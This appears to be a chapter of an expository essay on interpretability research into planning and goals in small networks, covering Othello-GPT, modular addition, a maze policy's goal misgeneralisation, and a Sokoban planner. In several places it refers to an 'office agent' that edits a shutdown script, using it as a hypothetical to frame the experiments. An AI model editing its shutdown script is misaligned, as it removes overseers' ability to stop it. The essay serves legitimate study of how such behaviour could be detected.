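In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves from games in which both players chose legal moves at random. Its input is only the moves so far, not the board, and it has to predict a legal next move. It fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

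Probes can read from the Othello network's activations whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player whose turn it is, or holds an opponent's disc. If an experimenter edits the activations to change which player a disc belongs to, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, so it uses this record of the board to make its predictions.

In 2024, researchers found that the model keeps this record using many local rules, rather than the obvious method of replaying the game and flipping the trapped discs after each move. Nikankin and colleagues cite this result alongside their own. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The neuron doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also fires in some positions where it shouldn't, and later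 layers have to correct the record.

The researchers found another 610 neurons that each detect board arrangements in which a particular move is legal. In the middle layers, ablating one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to each prediction. The researchers described their findings as interim and could not rule out that the model also uses a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

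Othello-GPT may be unable to replay a game move by move, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so by the time the network has worked out the board after one move, it is too late to use that board to work out the next one. The local rules may therefore reflect the limits of a transformer this size, which makes them weaker evidence of what training would favour in a network with more layers.

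To plan, Othello-GPT would also need to predict what a move would lead to, beyond knowing where the discs are. It would have to represent boards that don't exist yet, such as the one after a move to D3 and the opponent's reply, and judge which is better. The rule about A4 works out how a move changes the board, which is part of planning, but the network applies it to a move that a player has already made. Training didn't reward going further, because the players in the training games moved at random and the network wasn't trained to win.

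### One algorithm for modular addition

Some networks do learn a compact algorithm. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task, using a clock with 113 hours, and worked out in full how they solved it. The networks turn addition into rotation around a circle. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out the steps:

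1. The network represents each number *a* as cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*), which fix a point on a circle. The frequency ω determines how far the point moves when *a* increases by 1.
2. It combines the two numbers with the identity cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

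The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. On an ordinary clock, where one hour is 30°, adding 9 and 5 gives 270° + 150° = 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, and 3 scores almost as high, at cos 30° ≈ 0.87. On a second dial that turns five times as fast, 2 again scores 1 but 3 scores cos 150° ≈ −0.87, so the totals are 2 for the answer 2 and 0 for the answer 3. On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers score almost the same on the slowest dial, so the other frequencies matter even more.

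Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by ablating frequencies. They also found that the networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the rotation algorithm, and finally removed the memorised answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric solution in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

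### Whether the rules are parts of an algorithm

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) offers a rival account of ordinary addition, based on rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, so all numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles. Patching in positions calculated from this description had about 86% of the effect of patching in the real activations. However, they could not isolate the step that performs the rotation, and they accept that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses.

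The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 5 will fire for numbers with a certain remainder on division by 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as following a remainder rule. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that each neuron in networks trained on modular addition fires for a rough class of remainders, and the answer lies where these classes overlap. Three rules picked out 158 in much the same way, yet McCracken and colleagues describe the process as a single algorithm.

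A rule also describes only when a neuron fires, which may leave much of the calculation unexplained. In Naganna and colleagues' classification of addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, about four in five labels concern the result and one in five concern the numbers being added. The network has to combine the two numbers before a neuron can respond to sums that end in 4, and the label doesn't explain how it does this.

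An algorithm can also be hard to see if researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network does modular multiplication by turning it into addition, although multiplication had seemed to need a messier method. With a prime modulus, every remainder except 0 is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. The network's calculation is simple when described in terms of these exponents.

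Results from newer language models complicate both accounts. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. The directions that best matched the circles accounted for only 23% of the effect of changing the number inside the model, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. Juan and colleagues also found that the model holds information about the next digit before it writes the current one. Changing this information left the current digit unchanged and redirected the next one in 77.6% of cases. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, had found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in other models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

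### From arithmetic to everything else

These cases don't show that large networks consist of separate rules throughout. Most of the language-model experiments used small numbers and required an immediate answer, which suits a collection of partial rules. A transformer trained on modular addition can memorise answers at first and use a general algorithm later in training. A model can also use different methods for different tasks. Haiku adds with lookups, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it often chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

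More importantly, a network that uses an algorithm may still not be planning. A transformer that rotates numbers around a circle has a general method, but it doesn't choose between actions or judge their outcomes. A planner can also consist of lookups, as the one at the lever machine does, so finding lookups doesn't rule out planning. We can learn from the arithmetic studies how a network might predict the effects of a shutdown, but not whether it uses such predictions to decide what to do.

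They do suggest caution about experiments that remove a suspected cause and find that the behaviour continues. Most of the models' correct answers survived the loss of any one rule because other rules supported them. If the office agent has several overlapping responses to obstacles, ablating one may not stop it from editing the script, and that result would not be evidence that the agent had planned the edit.

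## A maze-running network with more than one goal

Unlike the arithmetic networks, a network that steers a mouse through a maze chooses between actions, and anyone can see which way the mouse is heading. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of such a network to find out what it is heading for. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which pass small filters over an image, so the activations keep the layout of the maze. At each step, it receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse by one square or leaves it where it is. It has no memory of earlier steps.

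Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for an earlier experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used 100,000 random mazes and a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The mouse started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Heading for the top right therefore brought the mouse close to the cheese, but it still had to find the right square.

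Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Goal misgeneralisation is defined only by behaviour, so a planner with the wrong goal and a collection of habits could both meet the definition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can happen when training maximises average reward, and finds that agents in grid mazes were less prone to it when training focused on how far they fell short of the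 best possible result.

### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went to the top right corner instead, and occasionally did neither. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each place. The most informative mazes have a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 such mazes.

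The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from three distances. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. A statistical model using all three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered its accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The network picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it computes, so no model could have predicted every outcome.

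In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that first announced the work, the mouse makes a four-square detour in one maze for cheese near the corner. In another maze, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it doesn't make a two-square detour. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context affects which one it pursues, much as shard theory would predict.

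The top-right corner does seem to be a destination, not just where the network ends up by habitually moving up and right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a maze network from the same family without any cheese, and it still headed for the top right. In one maze where the route there began with a step left, the network gave that step a probability of 96%.

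### Eleven maps of the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze, which makes 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and looked at the channels that changed. Channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere, and when they moved the cheese, the positive numbers moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to go to the cheese. They looked through all the channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese.

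To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze, a form of activation patching. If the channels matter only because they hold the location of the cheese, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the location was the same and in 40% when it was different. The channels therefore probably carry other information too, since the swap sometimes had an effect even when the location was the same.

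The results were weaker when averaged over all the squares in 30 mazes. The swap changed the probabilities of the moves by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it wasn't. For eleven other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner expected a larger difference for the cheese channels. However, most squares aren't forks, so the average could hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

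### Moving the target

The researchers then tried to send the mouse to places they chose. Without retraining the network, they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to the target. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues used the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

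score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The score is a typical probability per step, which makes short and long routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one activation in channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, though the paper shows this only in a heat map, without an average. The researchers infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

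A score of 0.647 doesn't mean the mouse reached the target 65% of the time. If each step of a ten-step route had that probability, the mouse would follow the route without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), though it could still reach the target after a wrong turn.

Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the target. When the researchers edited seven of the channels, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the path from the start to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for those 25 steps away from it. Even at that distance, the edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom right, but had not tested this.

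The network represents where a goal is, and researchers can find that representation and change it. But this gives them only partial control over the mouse, and their control is weakest when they want the mouse to do something very different from what it would have done otherwise.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other method changes all 32,768 activations. With the mouse at the start, the researchers record the activations with cheese in the maze and again without it. The difference is the "cheese vector":

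cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtract this vector at every step. At the starting square, this restores the activations for a maze without cheese, so the effect there is trivial. Elsewhere the mouse is in a different position, so the subtraction no longer restores those activations exactly. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the vector's effect wasn't just due to disruption.

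The researchers seem to have hidden the cheese from the mouse rather than removed its desire for cheese. The edited network often behaved exactly as the original did in a maze without cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas removing the desire would have made the mouse ignore cheese anywhere. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the network could already detect the cheese perfectly well.

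A reader of the blog post raised a similar objection, asking why channel 55 should be called part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than a belief about where the cheese is. One of the team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a target that tracks the cheese, so changing the location counts as changing the motivation. This use of the word is reasonable, but it leaves out the distinction that mattered at the lever machine. Editing channel 55 changes where the cheese appears to be without changing how much it is worth.

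A second vector comes closer to a value. The researchers altered a maze so that its paths reached farther into the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations in the original maze from those in the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going there and that the vector raises it. But subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go there, although we would expect it to if the vector simply raised or lowered a priority. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

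### How stable such goals are

Other studies have tested what maze agents prefer when training leaves the choice open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, as if it had learned to value yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a more complicated explanation. A computer image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the red values or only at the green ones. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the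 selection of mazes.

These agents were equally good at the task they were trained on, so their developers would have had no reason to expect different behavior. We may also give a goal the wrong name. "Yellow" was a good description of what the agents pursued until they were given a green option.

Preferences can nevertheless be quite orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of various shapes and colours, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave every object a single score per agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference:

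*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the other pairs. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could match all three preferences. An agent with a value for each object would make choices that scores can predict, but so might one that responds more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others.

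Brown and Young also found that what an agent learned to pursue in the first stage still influenced its choices after the second, even when the second target shared no features with the first. Something similar may have happened to the mouse. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), another study of the same network, suggests that the mouse may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese later, and that training may have ended before the first goal disappeared.

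### Whether the network compares routes

Some of the evidence fits a planner that compares the two routes at the decision square. In one example from Mini and colleagues, a longer walk to the cheese made the mouse far less likely to go for it, although the straight-line distances were the same. A longer walk also made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese in all 13 networks they compared, each trained with the cheese in a top-right block of a different size.

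The influence of straight-line distance is evidence against planning. Rewards that come later count for less in training, so a planner's choices should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, but not on its straight-line distance. However, the straight-line effect is less reliable, as it was absent in three of the 13 networks and reversed in a fourth.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization* examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network selects a move. Channel 121 in that layer acts as a signal to go up. The paper compared two mazes that differed by a single wall. The channel's total activation was 36.7 in the maze where the path to the cheese led up, and below 2 in the maze where it led right. So the activations at this layer already depend on where the walls are.

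The study then looked at decision squares where the total was above 30. In mazes like those in training, the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse's most likely move was almost always up too. With the cheese elsewhere, the most likely move was still up in 95% of mazes, but this led to the cheese in only 39%. In the rest, it led to the corner. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

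Based on this evidence, the study proposes that many components each push for a move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes. The network could be comparing routes this way if the strength of each push depended on what it predicted at the end of the route. The pushes could also be learned responses to arrangements of walls and cheese, with no prediction involved. Changing the cheese location represented in channel 55 would redirect the mouse in either case, so the redirection doesn't show whether the network compares routes.

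As with the shutdown script, editing the predicted result could tell these apart, but editing the apparent position of the cheese could not. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the cheese channels. None of these studies identified a representation of a whole route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban-playing network with channels that do represent paths.

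## A Sokoban player whose plans have been traced in its weights

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box can also block another box's only path. A bad push may not cause visible trouble until many moves later, so it is risky to respond only to what is nearby. When boards can be any size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

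In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. Its channels are grids laid over the board, as in the maze network, with 32 in each of its three layers. Unlike the maze network, it is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It also runs through its layers three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick. Within a layer, a square's activations depend mainly on those of the squares next to it, so information spreads across the board gradually.

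DRC has no built-in planner and learned from rewards alone: 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for solving the level, and −0.1 for every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area. The copy has only 1.29 million weights but solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

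### Time to think

Guez and colleagues noticed that the network solves more levels if it has extra time at the start. To give it time, experimenters show it the opening position repeatedly and ignore the moves it chooses. In the 2024 study, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate on the harder levels by 4.7%. In one level, the network without thinking steps moved box C first, then blocked box B while trying to push box A to its target. With thinking steps, it pushed A first, which left room for B. But the success rate dipped slightly after 16 steps, and the network solved one level with fewer than 32 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

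The trained agent also sometimes gives itself extra thinking time by pacing, or walking in a circle without touching a box. It usually does this within the first five moves, despite a 0.1 penalty for every step. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early pacing. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves it had made after the circle, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still. These agents stood still more often, but the total time they spent pacing or waiting stayed roughly the same.

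The pacing suggests that the network is computing something before it commits to a push. This is only weak evidence of planning, because extra time would help almost any calculation that takes several ticks. It could also help a large set of learned responses that correct one another.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network of their own and used probes to look for a plan in it. For each square of the board, one probe predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. Each probe receives only one layer's 32 activations for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that received only what is on the square. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network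 seems to store each piece of the plan at the square where it applies.

The box predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 levels. Over those ticks, the arrows matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. The ability to refine plans this way emerged in training alongside the benefit from thinking time. In versions of the network saved early in training, the probes could not yet read a good plan, and extra steps helped little.

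In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious but unworkable route, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, two boxes swapped targets. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which is one of their three conditions for planning. But the evidence consists of individual examples, and a network can change its plan without having evaluated the old one.

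The researchers tested the plan's influence on behaviour more thoroughly. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for moving along the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

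| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the player's route succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly between sets of random directions. Any disturbance on the short route may be enough to send the player the other way. The edits to the box's route in layer 3 are more convincing, because random directions almost never worked there.

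These were simple, hand-made levels. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) edited the plan one square at a time. They could turn a box in a chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, and in at least one new direction, without an obvious dead end, in 82.5%. Editing the player's own route worked much less often, in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases respectively. When they stopped editing, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it, as we would expect if it keeps recomputing its plan from the current board.

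AI agents have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans. The team had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' paper. It recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings on average, doing best on the probes and less well on the interventions, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. The experiment adds little evidence about Sokoban agents, since Du and Chung report no new mechanism. It also isn't a fully independent check, because Chung is an author of both papers and the AI models may have seen the original during training.

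### Channels that hold the route

A probe can show that a network has a plan, but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced that process in the weights of the 2024 network in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of routes. For example, a "box down" channel can be read without a probe because it is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box down.

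Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves into a short-term channel.

To check that the plan is in these channels, the researchers replaced their contents, which had built up over earlier moves, with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Replacing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

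The network extends the routes with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it. When "box right" is active at a square, one kernel adds activity to "box right" at the next square to the right, because a box pushed right ends up there and its next push has to start there. Other kernels extend routes backward by adding activity at the square the box would have come from. A third kind starts a turn, for instance when a straight route meets an obstacle.

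These kernels encode where a box goes when the player pushes it, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a transition model, which represents how an action changes the situation. Researchers found nothing similar in the maze studies.

### One box and one target

One of Taufeeque and colleagues' examples has a single box and two equally good routes to the target: down and then right, or right and then down. To follow what happens, suppose the box is at A1 and the target at C3, where the letters are columns, the numbers are rows counted from the top, and the floor around them is clear. Simplified a little, the network goes through these stages:

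| Stage | What is active in the path channels |
|---|---|
| The picture of the board comes in | "Down" and "right" at A1, where the box is; "right" at B3 and "down" at C2, from which a single push reaches the target |
| The kernels extend the routes forward | "Down" at A2 and "right" at B1 |
| The kernels extend the routes backward | "Right" at A3 and "down" at C1 |
| The network settles on one direction at A1 | "Down" remains and "right" fades |
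| The finished route | "Down" at A1 and A2, then "right" at A3 and B3 |

The two directions compete at A1 because each path channel strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how it turns a small lead into a decision. Suppose that at each round, a channel's new activation is twice its old one minus the other channel's:

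| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After one round | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| After two rounds | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The lead triples each time, from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.9. In the real network, "down" gets ahead because it strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. So the choice between these two routes comes from a small bias in the weights, which does no harm when the routes are equally good. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

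To push the box down from A1, the player must first get to the square above it. The "player down" channel marks this square by copying the "box down" channel one square up. Kernels like those for the boxes then connect this square to wherever the player is. A few more channels pick out the move that starts at the player's current square and pass it to the output. If the player is already above the box, it pushes down. The next picture of the board cancels the part of the route the player has just completed, and the rest stays for the following moves.

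In the published example, both routes are visible during the first time step. The network settles on "down" at the box's square during the second step, and it is still extending the plan at the start of the third.

### Dead ends and larger boards

On most boards, some routes are dead ends. In one 20-by-20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, the route growing backward from the target comes to a fork. The kernels that extend a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so the route continues straight, turns at a wall, and then runs into another wall. The network gives that last square a strongly negative activation. The kernels that extended the route now pass the negative value back along it, square by square, until it weakens the choice to go straight at the fork. The route then grows along the other branch and soon meets the one growing from the box.

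To test whether a prediction guides the plan, the researchers made the negative activations next to the wall positive, but left the wall in the picture. The network then planned a route straight through it. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same kind of edit stopped a failing route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the short-term figure is lower partly because negative values in those channels also have other causes, such as the competition between directions.

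This experiment is close to the one that would have helped with the office agent and its shutdown script. The researchers changed the network's internal signal that a route fails without changing its representation of the situation, and the plan changed accordingly. A direct rule linking the sight of a wall to a move elsewhere on the board would not respond to that change.

Knowing how the plan grows also let the researchers repair a failure. The original network can't solve a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level, which has 16 times the area of a training level. To run the network on boards this large at all, they had to replace its final layers, which accept only one size of board. The network failed because the activations in the path channels got weaker as the route got longer and died out after 10 to 15 squares, which is far enough on a training board. When the researchers multiplied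 the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved the level. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer back out of a wrong path.

This is good evidence that Taufeeque and colleagues have understood the main mechanism, since a wrong explanation of the weights would be unlikely to lead to a repair that works. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and most of these networks showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. But they haven't labeled 21 of the channels, and they can't explain how the network switches between boxes or why it sometimes chooses a different plan when the player is moved by one square.

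The network also predicts less than a chess program does. A chess program works out the whole position after each move, but DRC instead extends a route for each box separately. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

### Looking for the value of a plan

The network therefore forms plans, works out where pushes lead, and acts on the result. It is less clear whether it judges the results by a standard. The 2024 study looked for such a judgement and found none. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not do this.

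With each move, the network does output one estimate of the total reward still to come, called the critic's value. The training algorithm uses this estimate to tell whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. But nothing feeds it back into the layers that build the plan.

The researchers trained probes to read the critic's value from the activations, hoping they would also reveal a value for each plan. Probes given the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's value. Probes given one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and showed no pattern that would mark one plan as better than another. The whole-board probes probably just counted the squares the player was going to step on, because the number of steps left almost fully determines the reward to come.

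The later paper proposes that the path channels hold the value as well as the route. Targets raise the activity in these channels, obstacles lower it, and the kernels carry these changes along the route. The network then chooses the direction with the most activity. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to a *Q* function, which estimates how good a given action is in a given state. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call it, slightly more cautiously, "sort of a value function".

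On this basis, they say they have answered the question of whether agentic learned optimisers exist, meaning ones that search for actions to take in an environment. Earlier work had argued that transformers perform a kind of optimisation when they fit a line to examples in a prompt, but such a network isn't pursuing anything in an environment. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 study from the same organisation, FAR AI, had already called DRC a learned optimiser, but added that it might not behave like a system that maximises a utility function.

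### Six steps or ten

The cost of a step offers a way to test this reading. Suppose a box can reach a target by a route of 6 steps or one of 10. Placing the box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.1, so the rewards are:

- 6-step route: 1 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4
- 10-step route: 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0

A value function that matched the training reward would rate the short route 0.4 higher than the long one. Training also discounts later rewards, which adds to the short route's advantage. If the path channels held such values, activity at the box's square should be lower for a long route than for a short one, by an amount that depends on the number of extra steps. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations don't encode route length at all.

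The network nevertheless usually takes the short route, because that route connects first. If both ends of a route grow by one square per round, a 6-step route connects after three rounds and a 10-step route after five. By then, the short route has had two rounds to strengthen itself and suppress the longer one.

To test whether the network chooses a route by its length or by when its plan reaches the target, the researchers used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's memory. The network chose the long route, though the six extra squares would reduce its reward by at least 0.6. Both routes had reached the target, but the long one arrived with stronger activity because its last stretch was straight. When the researchers instead left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network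 chose the short one.

In ordinary play, the first route to connect is nearly always the shortest, so "take the shortest route" and "take the first route that works" lead to the same moves. It took an edit to the network's memory to show that it had learned the second rule. The researchers call the difference benign, which it is in Sokoban. But someone who searched this network for a stored penalty on long routes would find none, and might wrongly predict that it doesn't favor short ones.

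### Judging outcomes, or a rule built into the search

There is a reasonable case that a network that works like this judges outcomes. It builds several possible routes, follows each to see where the box would end up, drops the ones that end at a wall, and keeps one that ends at a target. Its choice of push depends on these results. A standard can be as simple as "a box on a target is good and a box against a wall is not", and a network that applies it to predicted outcomes is evaluating them, if only as successes and failures.

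DRC's preference for short routes looks different. It seems to come from the order in which DRC explores, as it does in breadth-first search, a method programmers often use to find the shortest way through a maze. Breadth-first search explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on, until it reaches the exit. Because it reaches nearer squares first, it finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, and nobody would say that it values short routes.

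This matters when the rewards change. Suppose some squares become muddy, and the player loses 1 point for crossing each one. A planner that stores the penalty for a step could update that number and start walking around the mud. DRC has no such number in its path channels, so we would expect it to keep connecting routes through the mud just as quickly unless further training changed its kernels.

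In the terms of the lever machine's table, none of these studies reports editing the worth of an outcome. Turning the wall's negative activations positive was like editing the prediction, and the network's plan changed accordingly. Raising or lowering the activity of a whole route is like editing a lever's final score, which would also change the behaviour of a habit. To edit the worth of an outcome, an experimenter would have to change how much a target counts without changing the extension kernels, perhaps by making one target worth more than another or by making some other object act as a target. This might well work, because the signals that start a route at a target and the kernels that extend it are separate sets of weights.

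An optimiser may be much simpler than DRC. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from the same line of research, describes a network that solves mazes by blocking off dead ends until only the path between two points is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but finds it of limited use for studying more capable optimisers because it can pursue so few goals. DRC also chooses which box goes where and revises its routes as it goes, but the standard it plans by is nearly as narrow.

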